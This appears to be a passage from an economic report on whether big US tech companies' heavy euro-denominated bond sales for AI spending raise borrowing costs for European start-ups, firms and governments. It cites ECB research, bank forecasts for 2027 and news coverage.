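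The ECB's November *Financial Stability Review* (2026) has a section titled *Big tech's growing presence in the euro-denominated bond market* (Vaz Cruz, 2026), whose authors include two of the four economists who wrote the August post. Its abstract, on the ECB's staff page for Anne Duquerroy, gives early evidence that insurers and pension funds are "modestly overweighting" hyperscaler bonds, meaning that these bonds make up a larger share of their holdings than of the index. Over time, this could crowd out other borrowers.

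The abstract also describes another way European companies could pay more to borrow. As hyperscalers' weight in the euro market grows, spreads there move more closely with US share prices. If investors lost faith in AI, a fall in American shares could widen spreads in Europe, even for companies with no AI business. This contagion would make borrowing more expensive when the boom ends, rather than while the hyperscalers are borrowing heavily, as crowding out does. Lagarde expects falling share prices and contagion between markets to matter more in such a shock than losses on AI debt, because euro-area investors still own little of it.

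### Would a start-up in Munich or Paris pay more?

The July article in The Next Web warned that a start-up with no connection to AI could pay more for its loans. Start-ups rarely sell investment-grade bonds. They raise money mainly by selling shares to venture capital funds, and those that borrow usually go to a bank or a specialised lender. A rise in bond spreads can therefore affect them only indirectly.

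Higher bond spreads affect other borrowers most directly through banks, which sell bonds to fund part of their lending, but the effect is very small. If a bank raises a fifth of its money this way and the spread on its bonds rises by 11 basis points, as the market's did in October, its average funding cost rises by about two basis points once it has replaced its old bonds. If it passes on the whole increase, a start-up with a €1m loan pays about €220 more a year. A half-point rise in general interest rates would add €5,000.

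Higher borrowing costs would matter more to a young company with a large loan. Mistral, an AI developer in Paris, borrowed $830m from seven banks in March 2026 to buy chips for a data centre, the largest AI debt deal in Europe that year, according to The Next Web. Even the full 11 basis points would cost it only about $900,000 a year, and as an AI company, Mistral doesn't show how borrowers in unrelated industries are affected.

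Start-ups could also lose out if larger companies switched from bonds to bank loans, leaving banks with less to lend to others. The opposite happened when the ECB was buying corporate bonds, as large companies sold more bonds and needed fewer loans, which freed bank credit for smaller ones. A company with a good rating wouldn't abandon the bond market over 11 basis points, so this effect would require a much larger rise in spreads or a market closed to new sales.

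Large European companies that buy software from start-ups may have less to spend. Goldman Sachs found that interest costs at companies in the STOXX 600, an index of large European shares, had risen by half as a share of sales since 2022, cutting earnings by more than 5%. The Chinese business news site Yicai reports this in *从美国到欧洲，AI融资热下暗藏“债券过剩”风险* (2026) and suggests that competition from AI bonds could force companies to cut investment and research. However, European interest rates rose sharply in 2022 and 2023, well before Alphabet sold its first euro bond, so the hyperscalers can have caused only a small part of the increase in companies' interest costs.

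Pension funds and insurers provide some venture capital, and a pension fund that can earn over 5% from Alphabet might expect more from a risky fund of start-ups. But a few tenths of a percentage point matter little to venture investors, who typically hope for returns of 20% or more a year. Start-ups outside AI face a bigger threat from AI companies that seek money from the same venture funds, and that competition would exist even if the hyperscalers borrowed only in dollars.

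The claim about Munich and Paris could therefore be true, but it is not very important. European start-ups face larger obstacles to raising money, including 27 national systems of company law. Euronews' *Overcome market fragmentation or miss the AI train, Lagarde warns the EU* (2026) describes a proposal for a single optional type of company, EU Inc., that would make it cheaper for them to set up and grow across borders. A medium-sized company that sells its own bonds is a better example of a borrower that might pay more because of the hyperscalers' borrowing.

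### Do governments pay more?

Governments compete with the hyperscalers most directly for the insurers and pension funds that buy very long bonds. An insurer that buys Meta's 2065 notes may buy fewer French or Italian bonds, and the government then has to offer a higher yield to find another buyer. Each extra basis point on a year's new debt costs France about €31m a year.

The amounts are still small. The long-dated notes that Alphabet sold in May and Meta sold in November totalled €5.75bn, less than the €8bn that France raised from a single 31-year bond in February. Many investors also have regulatory reasons to prefer government debt.

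Duquerroy and colleagues found no evident effect on euro-area governments' borrowing costs by August. They attribute this to the small size of the hyperscalers' bond sales and the strength of government bond markets. They contrast this with the United States, where demand for long-term funding to build AI has reportedly helped raise inflation-adjusted long-term yields.

News reports made the post sound more alarming than it was. Euractiv's *L’afflux d’obligations tech américaines pourrait faire grimper les coûts d’emprunt en Europe* opened with a warning that European states could pay more to borrow, and noted that the ten-year Bund yield had reached 3.32%, its highest since 2011, on the day the post appeared. The article later says that the economists saw no such effect yet, and it attributes the high yields to the escalating war with Iran and fears of inflation.

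On 3 November, between Alphabet's sale and Meta's, the Bund yield was practically the same, at 3.31%. French yields had risen a great deal in the meantime, but France's own politics and public finances explain that much better than competition from the hyperscalers, which should have raised German yields as well.

Concern still grew in November. *How AI giants could raise the cost of borrowing in Europe* (Martin, 2026), a report for the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, described US technology companies as competing with "cash-strapped European governments" for investors' money. According to Yicai, BNP's Hjort thinks the hyperscalers' presence in the euro market is now large enough for companies and governments to compete for the same funds.

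Lagarde's own position is less clear. Hedgeweek reported on 3 November that she had linked big technology companies' borrowing to rising government yields. Three days later, she wrote in her letter that the evidence showed no significant effect on EU government yields. Her earlier remarks may have been about global yields, since she also wrote that AI spending and heavy government borrowing are increasing competition for money worldwide.

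European governments could pay more even if the hyperscalers never sold another euro bond, because large investors can choose between American and European debt. If borrowing in dollars pushes up US government yields, some investors will move their money into US debt until European yields rise too. The hyperscalers sold several times as many bonds in dollars as in euros in 2026, so this effect may well be larger than that of their euro bonds. It is very hard to measure because war, inflation and government deficits were also raising yields in both the US and Europe. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* attributes the rise in long-term yields to higher inflation and growing worries about public finances. Xinhua's *ECB warns of looming risks from AI valuations, sovereigns, geopolitics* (2026) reports that the ECB expects long-term government yields to rise further in the coming years.

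Yicai also cites a study from the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. The study found that cities and regions in some European countries tended to pay more to borrow where AI was spreading fastest. In the United States, it linked AI investment to lower borrowing costs for local governments. These findings concern AI's local effects on public finances and provide little evidence about competition from Amazon's bonds.

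Lagarde advises governments to keep their finances sound, which would help regardless of why their yields are rising. She also wants the EU to complete its savings and investments union, a set of reforms meant to connect national capital markets and move more of Europe's savings into investments. If the reforms worked, more money would be available to all borrowers.

### What European borrowers gain

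The hyperscalers also benefit the euro market, and their long bonds may be the most useful part for other companies. A European company that wants to borrow for twenty years has had few similar bonds to price its own against, and investors are wary of buying what they can't easily value. Regular sales by Amazon and Alphabet give both sides prices to compare. Duquerroy and colleagues describe this as building the long end of the yield curve, the line that connects yields at different maturities.

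They also list more technology bonds and higher ratings as benefits, because both were scarce in the euro market. Lagarde adds that new kinds of bonds can attract a broader range of investors, which would make borrowing in the market cheaper for other companies too. An American fund that starts buying euro bonds because of Alphabet can also lend to Siemens. But it might buy only Alphabet's bonds, and so far there is little evidence either way.

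The November review raises a concern about the same long bonds. Hyperscalers have quickly become a large part of the market for long corporate bonds in euros, and only a few companies issued that debt. Bad news about one of them could raise the yields that European companies use as a reference, just when they need to borrow.

### How much more is coming in 2027?

Most forecasters expect the hyperscalers to borrow far more in 2027. In July, Goldman Sachs forecast $400bn of bonds, which would cover around 35% of the companies' capital spending, Murugaboopathy reports. That implies spending of more than $1.1tn. Goldman had raised its forecast to $420bn by early November. The Dutch bank ING expected about €60bn of the 2027 borrowing to be in euros.

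| Forecast for 2027 | Made by | Amount | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers' bonds, all currencies | Goldman Sachs | $420bn | Yicai |
| Hyperscalers' bonds, all currencies | BNP Paribas | about $400bn | The Next Web |
| Hyperscalers' bonds in euros | ING | about €60bn | Yicai |
| US companies' bonds in euros | BNP Paribas | €80bn to €90bn | Hedgeweek |
| Net supply of investment-grade corporate bonds in euros | BNP Paribas | €192bn | Hedgeweek |

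ING's forecast of €60bn is about 55% more than the hyperscalers borrowed in euros in 2026. It could easily be wrong, since Morgan Stanley's forecast of €50bn for 2026 looks likely to be about 30% too high. ING's figure also excludes other companies, which Lagarde expects to sell more AI-related bonds.

If both banks are right, the hyperscalers' euro borrowing would rise by about €21bn, only about a quarter of the roughly €87bn increase in all companies' net supply that BNP expects. European companies would face more competition from one another and from other American borrowers, as well as from Amazon and Alphabet. Governments would also be selling more, since BNP forecasts a record $3.7tn of net supply worldwide across all types of bonds.
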